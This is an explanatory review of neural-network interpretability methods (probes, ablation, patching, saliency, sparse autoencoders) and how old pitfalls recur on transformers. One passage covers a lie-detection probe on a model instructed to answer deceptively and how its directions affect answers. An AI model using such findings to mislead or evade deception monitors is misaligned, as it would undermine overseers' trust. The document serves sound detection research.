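# Known pitfalls of neural network analysis methods and their rediscovery on new architectures

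## What are these methods, and what counts as rediscovering a pitfall?

Neural network interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network between input and output. Researchers rely on a fairly small set of methods. They train small classifiers on a network's internal values, disable parts of the network, copy values from one run into another, and map which parts of an input mattered. Each method can mislead in particular ways. Researchers described many of these problems in image classifiers and older language networks, before the transformer became the standard architecture for language models. Several of the same mistakes later reappeared in work on transformers.

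### Networks and their activations

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are vectors of numbers in between. Those in-between numbers are the network's *activations*, and they differ from input to input. The functions contain numbers too, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and afterwards they stay fixed. During training, f₃ only ever receives values of H₂ that real inputs produce, so nothing guarantees sensible behaviour on other values. Inputs, activations or combinations of activations that do not occur when the network runs normally are *off-distribution*.

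Architectures differ in what the layers do.

**Convolutional networks** mostly process images. Each layer slides small filters across the image, so it detects the same pattern wherever it occurs. These networks took over computer vision after 2012, when one reached an error rate of 16.4% on the ImageNet benchmark, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013).

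**Recurrent networks** process a sequence one item at a time and carry a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds learned gates that control what the state keeps and drops.

**Transformers** keep a vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to this vector twice. First, several attention heads each add a weighted sum of information from other positions. Then a feedforward block, whose individual values are called neurons, adds its output.

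**State-space models** such as Mamba carry a fixed-size state along the sequence, like earlier recurrent networks, but their update is simple enough that training can run over the whole sequence in parallel. Mamba has no attention heads, and the current token determines how much of the state is kept.

### Five methods on one classifier

Suppose a small network takes a film review and outputs a score from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). For the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", it outputs 0.8.

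A *probe* is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from the network's activations. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied convolutional image networks and compared probes to thermometers because they measure the network without influencing it. Those probes were linear, meaning that they multiply the activations by a weight matrix and add a constant, and training changes only the matrix and the constant. On the sentiment classifier, a researcher could record the second-layer activations for thousands of words and train a probe to predict whether each word is an adjective. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives nearly the same example, a probe for parts of speech on a sentiment model. It is a good example because nobody trained the classifier to recognise parts of speech. The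 property is *decodable* if the probe succeeds on new reviews, but it is *used* only if changing it inside the network would change the score.

*Ablation* means replacing a component's activation with an uninformative value to see how the output changes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, express the importance of a component A as a difference,

Δ = (average loss with A ablated) − (average loss of the intact network)

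so a large Δ suggests that the network depended on A. The formula leaves open what goes in A's place. This *replacement value* can be zero, the component's mean over a dataset, its value on some other randomly drawn input, or a constant that the researcher optimises to do the least damage. On the sentiment classifier, one could fix a second-layer neuron at its average over all reviews and measure how far the scores move.

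*Activation patching* means copying an activation from one run of the network into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves an activation, then runs the second with the saved activation written over its counterpart, and checks whether the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". The choice of pair determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts are English and both concern a landmark's location, so patching picks out only components that handle the difference between the landmarks. On the sentiment classifier, one could copy a second-layer activation from "the acting is superb" into the run on "the acting is dreadful". Results often take the form of a recovery fraction,

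(patched score − original "dreadful" score) / ("superb" score − original "dreadful" score)

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it restored the whole difference. Patching in the opposite direction, from "dreadful" into "superb", tests something else: whether the activation was necessary for the high score, and not whether it is sufficient to produce one.

Some papers count ablation as a kind of activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points this out and proposes reserving the term for swaps between runs. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a patched value is at least one that the network produced on some real input, whereas a zero inserted by ablation may not be.

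A *saliency map* scores each part of the input, and the score is meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented saliency maps for image classifiers that highlighted the areas of a picture supporting a given class. Saliency maps usually rely on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes. Variants multiply the gradient by the input value, or average gradients along a straight path from a blank baseline input to the real one (integrated gradients). On the sentiment classifier, a saliency map might give "superb" a high score and "the" a low one.

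A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a model trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features out of a large learned set. An encoder φ turns the activation vector a into feature strengths, a decoder ψ turns them back, and training minimises

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most features to zero. Researchers supply no labels and name the features afterwards. An SAE on the sentiment classifier's second layer might learn a feature that is active mainly on "drags", "tedious" and "overlong", which a researcher would call a boredom feature.

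### Pearl's three rungs

Probing and ablation answer different kinds of question. The standard way to describe the difference comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, often pictured as the rungs of a ladder.

*Association*, written P(y | x), concerns what tends to occur together. For example, sales records are enough to establish that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.

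*Intervention*, written P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens when somebody sets x, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. We cannot answer such questions from records alone, because the people who took aspirin may have differed from those who did not.

*Counterfactuals*, written P(y_x | x′, y′), concern a single case whose outcome is already known. For example, if I took aspirin (x′) and my headache went away (y′), would it have gone away without the aspirin? A trial on many patients does not show this, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the drug.

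A model that can answer questions on a higher rung can also answer those below it, but evidence from a lower rung is not enough to answer questions on a higher one. Suppose that neuron 7 in the second layer of the sentiment classifier is high on positive reviews. It might raise the score. Or an earlier layer could respond to words of praise and drive both neuron 7 and, by another route, the score, while neuron 7 itself has no effect on the score. Any number of recorded runs would fit both explanations, but setting neuron 7 by hand and re-running the network would tell them apart.

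Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, assign the main interpretability methods to rungs. Applied to neuron 7, their scheme looks like this:

| Rung | Question about the classifier | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Is neuron 7 higher on reviews that get a high score? | Probes, saliency maps, SAEs |
| Intervention | If a researcher sets neuron 7 to zero, how do scores change on average? | Ablation, activation patching |
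| Counterfactual | This review scored 0.8. What would it have scored with neuron 7 at zero? | None without a further account of what stays fixed |

Training an SAE and naming its features are on the first rung, but a researcher can also use an SAE to intervene, by switching off a learned feature and watching the output.

The placement of saliency maps is more debatable. Joshi and colleagues put them on the first rung because computing one changes nothing in the system. But a gradient follows from the network's own equations and gives the exact effect of a vanishingly small change to the input, which a correlation over past runs does not. The effect of removing "superb" altogether may be quite different, and so may the effect on another review. Researchers can also make a saliency map by intervening on the input, hiding part of it and running the network again, as *Visualizing and Understanding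 Convolutional Networks* did with patches of an image.

The third rung also needs a qualification. A network like the sentiment classifier has no internal randomness, as Asiaee notes, so a given input and intervention fix the output completely. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablated layers, starts from the same property. Pearl's patient cannot take the trial twice, but the same review can be run through the classifier again with the intervention, and the second run shows what would have happened in that single case. For this classifier, that largely answers the objection from Joshi and colleagues, who hold that patching stops at the second rung because a counterfactual requires a model of what would have stayed the same.

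When a language model picks its words at random, a text it writes after an intervention differs from the original partly by chance. To account for this, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, treat sampling as adding a random number to each candidate word's score and picking the word with the highest total. They infer random numbers consistent with the text the model actually wrote, then reuse them to regenerate the text under the intervention. The result still depends on how the random numbers are assumed to enter the calculation, because two sampling schemes can give the same probabilities under every intervention but produce different counterfactual texts.

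Much of the literature uses these words more loosely. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls an activation "counterfactual" if the component would not naturally take it on the given input. This definition covers every ablation, so it mixes the second rung with the third. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts probing, which finds correlations, with patching, which allows "definitive causal claims". The contrast is correct, but "definitive" is too strong, because a patching result holds for one replacement on one set of prompts and does not rule out other components that would have had the same effect.

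It is uncertain how common such overstatement is. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their methods supported. But they judged a claim's strength largely by its verb, such as "encodes" or "mediates", and many researchers use those verbs out of habit, so the figure is better evidence about wording than about what the researchers believed.

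### The test for a rediscovery

Complaints that interpretability research repeats itself are common. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, who describe a split between two research communities that study language models, write that current work is often "reinventing their methods and rediscovering their findings", meaning those of the older community. To check a charge like that case by case, one needs a stricter definition. A pitfall counts as rediscovered if it meets three conditions:

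1. Somebody had already documented it for the same method, on another architecture or another kind of system.
2. Researchers then made the error on a new architecture and left out the known control, meaning a comparison that would have exposed it.
3. Later work demonstrated the pitfall again on the new architecture.

The first condition depends on dates, which are easy to establish for probes because Belinkov gathered the existing criticisms and controls into one review in 2021. The second requires a published claim that went wrong or went unchecked. This excludes careful researchers who follow good practice by repeating an old test on a transformer to see whether the old warning holds there. People who knew about a control and skipped it meet the condition, as do people who had never heard of it. The third excludes cases where the old warning might apply but has not been shown to, since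 an error that ruined results on an LSTM could be harmless on a transformer.

Two other situations resemble rediscovery. One is a new pitfall. In 2022, Meng and colleagues popularised a form of patching that corrupts a transformer's input with random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that it is highly sensitive to the amount of noise, and that with slightly less, the model can recover the right answer anyway. The procedure was developed on transformers, so researchers who worked earlier on image classifiers could hardly have warned about this setting. The other is a warning that people carried over and heeded. Critics argued in 2019 that attention weights, the numbers that determine how much an attention head takes from each position, are a poor guide to what drives an output. In later work on transformers, researchers still display attention patterns as if they were saliency maps, but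 according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they more often check them with interventions.

The definition is loosest about what counts as "the same method". SAEs are a hard case because, unlike ordinary probes, they are trained without labels. Saphra and Wiegreffe nevertheless treat them as unsupervised probes that inherit the older criticisms. That seems right for the criticism that finding a feature doesn't show that the network uses it, since both methods fit a model to recorded activations without intervening on the network. Criticisms about labels, such as a probe's capacity to memorise them, apply less directly to SAEs.

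Three errors are the most likely to be rediscovered. The first is treating a successful probe as evidence that a property affects the network's output, when the probe shows only that the property can be decoded from the network's activations. The second is ablating a component and treating the whole drop in performance as a measure of its importance, when some of the drop can come from abnormal activations created by the replacement value. The third is accepting a saliency map as an explanation of the network's reasoning, when the map mostly shows the visible structure of the input and would look much the same if the network had learned something else.

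## Does a successful probe show that the network uses what the probe finds?

A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe finds, because fitting the probe does not involve the layers after the one being probed. A part-of-speech probe on a sentiment classifier would score the same whether or not the later layers used parts of speech.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before transformers existed. In a practice called decoding, they train classifiers on recordings of brain activity to predict what a person is looking at. Many took successful decoding as evidence of what the brain represents.

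### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. According to the dictum, a classifier's ability to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They define a representation as a state that carries information and plays a role in the system because it carries that information, so their "represented" is close to "used".

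The argument for the dictum relies on linear classifiers. A neuron roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does, so a single downstream neuron could extract anything that a linear classifier can. Neuroscientists already distrusted nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information in forms that the brain could not use. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. They exploit any weighted combination that separates the experimental conditions, including artefacts of the recording, and that combination need not be the one the brain uses.

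One can make a similar argument for linear probes on neural networks, where the premise is better supported. Apart from a rescaling, a transformer layer does begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. But training determines which sums the layer takes, and the sum the probe computes may not be one of them.

Neuroscientists know enough about visual motion to check the dictum. In one brain-imaging experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex (V1) but only 65% from area V5/MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of the neurons in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. The higher accuracy in V1 is probably due to a response bias that is absent in MT+ and has little to do with how either area encodes motion. A classifier can also miss information that a region does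 represent. In macaques, recordings from single neurons show that certain face-selective regions strongly represent whose face the animal sees, but a classifier could not decode this from brain scans of the same regions.

Some of this trouble arises because the scanner averages over many neurons at once. Researchers who study artificial networks avoid that part of the problem because they can record every activation exactly. But their classifiers can still exploit any information that improves prediction, and they can still decode a representation that differs from the one the network uses. For example, the simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features.

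Neuroscientists also tried to find out which decodable information the brain uses. In an early experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people judged shapes while in a scanner, and the shape category could be decoded from two parts of their visual system. In the lateral occipital cortex, it could be decoded when people answered correctly but not when they answered wrongly. Retinotopic cortex showed no such difference, which suggests that only the lateral occipital cortex drove the answers. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but consider it insufficient, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. By 2019 the warning had appeared in review articles. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) list as a limitation of decoders that they cannot in general be interpreted as models of information processing in the brain.

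### Large weights in the wrong place

There is a second, more specific mistake. Having trained a linear probe, a researcher may look at its weights to see which neurons carry the property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this fails, and their simplest example takes two lines. Let two neurons have the activations

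x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

where s is the signal of interest and n is independent noise. The best linear readout is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly, so the probe's weight vector is w = (1, −1). The second neuron gets as large a weight as the first although it contains no signal. The probe needs it because it measures the noise, and subtracting it cleans up x₁.

Suppose that the next layer uses only x₁, which is a noisy copy of the signal. A researcher who assumed that the probe's weights describe the network's mechanism would conclude that x₂ is half of it, and would then find that ablating x₂ changes nothing.

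Haufe and colleagues propose a correction. For a single readout ŝ = wᵀx, they replace the weights by the pattern

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example,

Σₓw = (Var(s) + Var(n) − Var(n), Var(n) − Var(n)) = (Var(s), 0)

and since ŝ = s, dividing by Var(s) gives a = (1, 0). The pattern measures how each neuron varies together with the signal, and it correctly leaves out x₂.

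The size of the error depends on how much noise the neurons share. If x₂ also had its own noise with variance V, its best weight relative to x₁'s would be −Var(n) / (Var(n) + V), which goes to zero as V grows. The error can be worse than in the first example. In another case from the same paper, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice the weight of the first despite having no class information. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0). Weights are safe to read directly only if the channels are uncorrelated. Haufe and colleagues say this is hardly ever true of brain recordings, and there is no reason to expect it of a network's activations.

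The correction shows which neurons carry the signal, but not whether the network uses it. For example, a third neuron, x₃ = s, that no later layer takes as input would have a pattern entry of 1, even though ablating it would have no effect. So a covariance pattern fixes the second mistake, but the decoder's dictum is still false.

This warning drew attention. Haufe and colleagues wrote partly with surgeons in mind, who might use such weights to decide where to cut, and the paper won the journal *NeuroImage*'s best-paper award for 2014.

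### Properties that the task does not need

Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who probed language networks could choose what the network learned. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used this control to build networks for which a given property was useless.

The networks were trained on natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. From a standard dataset, the researchers kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 pairs for training. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it could not help a network choose between the answers. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then probed both versions for tense, and did the same with the grammatical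 number of the subject and of the object. The networks were bidirectional LSTMs, which read a sentence in both directions, and a simpler model that adds up word vectors.

The probes did about equally well on both versions. For an LSTM that averages its hidden states, the results were as follows (guessing gives 50%):

| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
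| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of the decodable information came from word vectors trained on an earlier task. When this LSTM started from random word vectors instead, tense accuracy on the full dataset fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and accuracy on the matched samples was still almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training (63.8% against 63.1%).

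A synthetic experiment in the same paper shows that networks can keep useless information even when it varies throughout training. The tense experiment could not show this, because its network was trained only on the past tense and may have had no reason to discard tense, and the probe's present-tense sentences were new to it. In the synthetic experiment, networks had to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and half of the strings had a *c* inserted at a random place. The *c* carried no information about the answer, yet probes detected it well above chance. The probes did worse on networks with fewer hidden units. Spare capacity is therefore a plausible reason why networks keep useless information, since ordinary training does not penalise them for it.

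Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to future work, but others took up the question almost at once.

### Amnesic probing

If a network uses a property, removing it should hurt the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a method and applied it to BERT, a transformer trained to predict words from their context. They removed information in repeated rounds:

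1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix W, to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the nullspace of W, meaning the directions to which W does not respond. This classifier can no longer tell the cases apart.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label, to within one percentage point.

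The rest of the network then runs on the cleaned activations, and the change in word prediction measures how much the network relied on what was removed. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for the last layer, with the words visible to BERT. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
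| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntactic dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence for the gap. A probe finds phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing them does no damage. But this result covers only the last layer, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, as in its training, removal lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removal at some of the middle layers also had an effect.

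Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance across the six properties (the rank correlation is about 0.09 in size, p = 0.871). This evidence is weaker because six points can't establish much. They also decline to rank the properties by importance, because they had to remove very different numbers of directions for different properties.

**The objection from collateral damage.** Removal can destroy more than the property. The two-neuron example shows how. Projecting out the probe's direction (1, −1) turns the activations (s + n, n) into

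(n + s/2, n + s/2)

The signal is now in x₂, where it was absent before. A second classifier can still partly decode it, so the procedure runs again and removes the only direction left, which gives (0, 0). A network that reads only x₂ never used s, but this removal wipes out its input, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that s was important to it. Here, subtracting the readout along the covariance pattern instead, x − (1, 0)·(x₁ − x₂), removes only the signal and leaves (n, n). The measured damage therefore depends on how one removes a property as well as on whether the network uses it. Removal can also leave activations off-distribution, which causes further damage.

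Elazar and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two replies. One is to compare targeted removal with random removal. This control works well for coarse parts of speech, where random removal lowers word-prediction accuracy by 4 points and targeted removal lowers it by 32. It does not work for dependency labels, because removing up to 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves very little, and random removal is nearly as destructive as targeted removal. With the predicted word hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal. By their own rule, similar damage from the control means there is no evidence of use, yet they list dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction.

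They also replied by restoring the property. They attached the correct label to each cleaned activation, as a short learned vector, and retrained the final step. Word accuracy returned to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels. A full recovery shows that the label is enough to make up for the damage. They acknowledge that it does not show the label was all they removed, since a retrained network may compensate by other means.

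The kinds of errors BERT made are stronger evidence than either control. With the predicted word hidden, removing information about coarse parts of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Out of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT replaced 200 with a noun or verb before the removal and 3,982 after it. General damage is unlikely to produce this pattern, but one would expect it from a network that no longer distinguishes word classes.

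Removal can also be incomplete. The procedure deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can rebuild the property from what remains. In one set of tests on the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy on coarse parts of speech. A property that seems unused may therefore have survived in another form.

Despite these problems, the method produced results that contradicted a published interpretation of BERT. Tenney and colleagues had assigned linguistic processing to particular layers based on where probes could easily extract the information, and had placed parts of speech in the early layers. Elazar and colleagues found that probes could decode coarse parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but that removing this information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. The two teams used different sizes of BERT, which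 may explain some of the disagreement. The case still meets the definition of a rediscovery. Neuroscientists had documented the pitfall, researchers studying a new architecture inferred processing from what probes could extract without testing whether the network used it, and an intervention then showed that extractability and use differed.

### The same gap in large language models

By 2026 most researchers who report this gap know that it is old. They add details about how the results of probing and intervention differ.

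**A useful direction with misleading weights.** *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a published probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. The model received factual statements and an instruction to answer deceptively. Despite the paper's title, the probe's direction did affect the model's answers. Removing it from the activations flipped the True/False answer on 18.1% of statements. The question was which parts of the direction caused these flips.

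To find out, the researchers used an SAE with 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's weight vector, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each feature, measured with gradients. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. Then they ablated different sets of 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's own score |
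| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as the features high on both lists, but flipped half as many answers. This resembles the mistake Haufe and colleagues described, with SAE features in place of electrodes, though the mechanism may be different. An aligned feature can be unimportant because it is rarely active, and the set in the first row did well because its selection took activation into account. Selecting by activation would not screen out a noise-cancelling feature like x₂, which is often active and contributes a lot to the probe's score. The experiment does not show whether Gemma has such features.

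In the same study, ordinary logistic-regression probes trained with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, all had training accuracies between 98% and 100%. But the 30 most heavily weighted features in the unpenalised probe barely overlapped with those in the most strongly penalised one (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1). If equally accurate probes weight different features, the weights cannot be a reliable guide to what the model uses.

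The evidence comes from one layer of one model. The contrast was also smaller when the researchers ranked features on half of the data and ablated them on the other half, with 12.2% flips for features on both lists and 8.5% for features that only the probe favoured. Tiwari and colleagues treat the difference between what can be decoded and what the network uses as established, and credit work on language models, including amnesic probing. They cite no neuroscience, so they omit the older result about weights. The probe may still be a good lie detector, since lie detection only requires prediction.

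**Decodable but hard to steer.** In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (April 2026) compared decoding with steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to make a chosen answer more likely. They estimated a direction for each parent category, such as "part of France". Decoding succeeded if the right category's direction matched the activation best. Steering succeeded if, for example, subtracting the "part of France" direction from the activations for Paris and adding the "part of Germany" direction made Germany the more probable answer.

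In Llama 3.2 3B, decoding succeeded in 90% of cases for organisms and steering in 65%. In Qwen3 14B, decoding still succeeded in 80% of cases, but steering in only 12%. Directions also transferred between domains better for decoding than for steering. Steering with random directions of the same size almost never worked (0.14% on Llama 3.1 8B, against 56% for the estimated directions), so its success depended on the direction.

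The low figure for Qwen3 14B shows that these particular directions give little control over the answer, but it does not show that the model makes no use of category membership. The researchers tested only items that each model had already answered correctly, so the model must get the category from somewhere. It may use the same information in another direction or in a nonlinear form. Sakata and colleagues call the distinction between encoded and used information well known, and cite Elazar and colleagues for it.

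**Decodable but not selectively removable.** In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both text and images. They computed the direction that separates a model's average activation on text from its average on images, and removed it while the model solved text-only problems. They concluded that the model used the direction for spatial reasoning if removing it hurt performance on spatial problems much more than on logical ones.

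In Chameleon-7B, the probing and removal results agreed. Removal did the most harm at the layer where the probe did best, lowering accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points while raising accuracy on Boolean expressions by 5.6. The results disagreed in BAGEL, a model with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. A probe along the direction taken from the understanding pathway reached an accuracy of 0.73, clearly above random directions, but removing that direction did not harm performance on spatial problems more than on logical ones. Removing the direction taken from the generation pathway harmed performance on spatial problems by 16.8 points more than on logical ones.

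When the researchers removed 16 directions from the understanding pathway, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial problems and by 32.3 points on the controls. The effect was not selective for spatial problems, but that does not show that the model makes no use of the spatial information. Either the model uses this information but mixes it with information that other tasks need, or the removal simply caused collateral damage. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues cite Belinkov's review for the gap between what a probe finds and what a network uses. They present as new a set of three measurements to explain the gap, one of which is the angle between the direction a probe reads and the direction that affects the output.

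*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) followed two small language models through 19 stages of training. For twelve properties, it compared probe scores with the share of the training loss's sensitivity that fell within the directions the probes read. Probe scores mostly rose and then stayed level. For some properties, including parts of speech, this share peaked early and then fell while the probe score remained high. Sensitivity to small changes is not the same as use, but the result is a reason not to treat a rising probe score as evidence that the network relies more on the property. The paper also cites amnesic probing as the earlier demonstration that a high probe score does not establish use.

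**A probe can find the right answer even when the model's output is wrong.** *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight language models on questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer that follows from the premises in at least 96.9% of cases, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right in 35% to 52.5%, about what guessing would give. The paper presents this mismatch as one that nobody had systematically studied. However, it cites earlier reports that activations can contain information missing from a model's answers, so its claim to novelty is best taken to cover causal questions and the paired measurement of probe and output.

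They interpret the gap to mean that the model has the answer but cannot output it. The brain-decoding literature suggests a simpler interpretation, that the probe extracts something the model does not use when it answers.

To test whether Qwen2.5-7B uses what a probe finds, researchers removed a direction from its activations and measured how well it still distinguished pairs of prompts with opposite answers. The difference between its output probabilities on the two prompts shrank by 96.3%, while removing a random direction barely changed it. But the researchers had derived the direction from the differences between the activations of such pairs, so removing it makes the paired activations more alike almost by construction, whatever those differences consist of. LEACE, which erases all linearly readable information about a label, reduced the difference in output probabilities by only 21.6%.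 Shifting the activations along the original direction, without removing anything, did not reliably change the answers. The model's sensitivity to the wording of paired prompts thus seems to depend mostly on something other than the linearly decodable answer.

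## How good do the methods look on networks that have learned nothing?

On several standard measures, the methods look almost as good on random networks as on trained ones. A probe can identify parts of speech from the activations of an LSTM with random weights, and an SAE can find features in a random transformer that fit short English descriptions about as well as features from a trained one. Amnesic probing showed that a network may not use a property that a probe finds. The results on random networks suggest that the network may not even have learned it.

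The input, the architecture and the method's own capacity can each produce a high score. The words of a film review reveal much of its sentiment, so a probe may be able to predict the sentiment from almost anything computed from them. An LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words whatever its weights are. A probe with enough parameters and labelled examples can learn a task by itself.

Comparing a probe with random guessing does not rule out any of this. A better comparison is a *null model*, a system known to lack the learned mechanism in question, such as the same network with random weights. Both networks have the same layers and are tested with the same inputs and probe, so the only evidence of learning is how much better the probe does on the trained network.

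### Why random layers keep information

Let e be the vector of d numbers that stands for a word, and let a random layer multiply it by a matrix W with at least d rows:

h = We

If the entries of W are random, its columns are almost certainly independent, so some matrix W⁺ undoes the multiplication and e = W⁺h. Now suppose that a linear probe on the word vectors computes vᵀe. Then

vᵀe = (vᵀW⁺)h

so a linear probe with weights vᵀW⁺ makes exactly the same predictions from the random layer's output. Anything linearly decodable from the input is still linearly decodable one random layer later.

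Real layers also have nonlinear steps, which can destroy information but can help a probe too. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, start from a 1965 result that classes become more likely to be linearly separable when a nonlinear function maps them into a high-dimensional space. Engineers had long used this effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network's weights random and train only a classifier that reads its state. Zhang and Bowman (2018) point out in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that this approach has worked for speech recognition.

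### Untrained sentence encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, built ten probing tasks for encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. One of their encoders was a bidirectional LSTM with random weights, though the word vectors it received were pretrained. The table compares probe accuracy on this encoder, on the same architecture trained to translate English into French, and on a plain average of the word vectors.

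| Property | Average of word vectors | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Number of the subject | 82.1% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 68.1% | 71.8% | 81.9% |
| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 50.8% | 70.6% | 73.7% |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% |

The tense score comes from the input. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the sentence, so averaging the words is enough. The score for swapped words comes mostly from the architecture. An average ignores word order and does no better than guessing, but a recurrent network's state depends on order even if its weights are random. Training raises the score most on top-level phrases, by about 10 points. It lowers the score in the last row, presumably because translation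 doesn't require the encoder to keep exact words in an easily readable form.

The baseline depends on the architecture. An untrained convolutional encoder reached only 78.2% on tense and 47.5% on top-level phrases, so an untrained LSTM would be the wrong baseline for convolutional encoders.

An untrained network's score also depends on details of the set-up. Conneau and colleagues found that their untrained LSTM detected when they had replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one 73.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they suspected that the architecture had some helpful bias. Wieting and Kiela got 49.7% from a random LSTM on the same task. Among other differences, they had changed how their encoders treat padding, the blank symbols that bring short sentences up to a common length, and they warn that padding can favour some methods on some tasks. The 73.3% may therefore be weak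 evidence about LSTMs in general.

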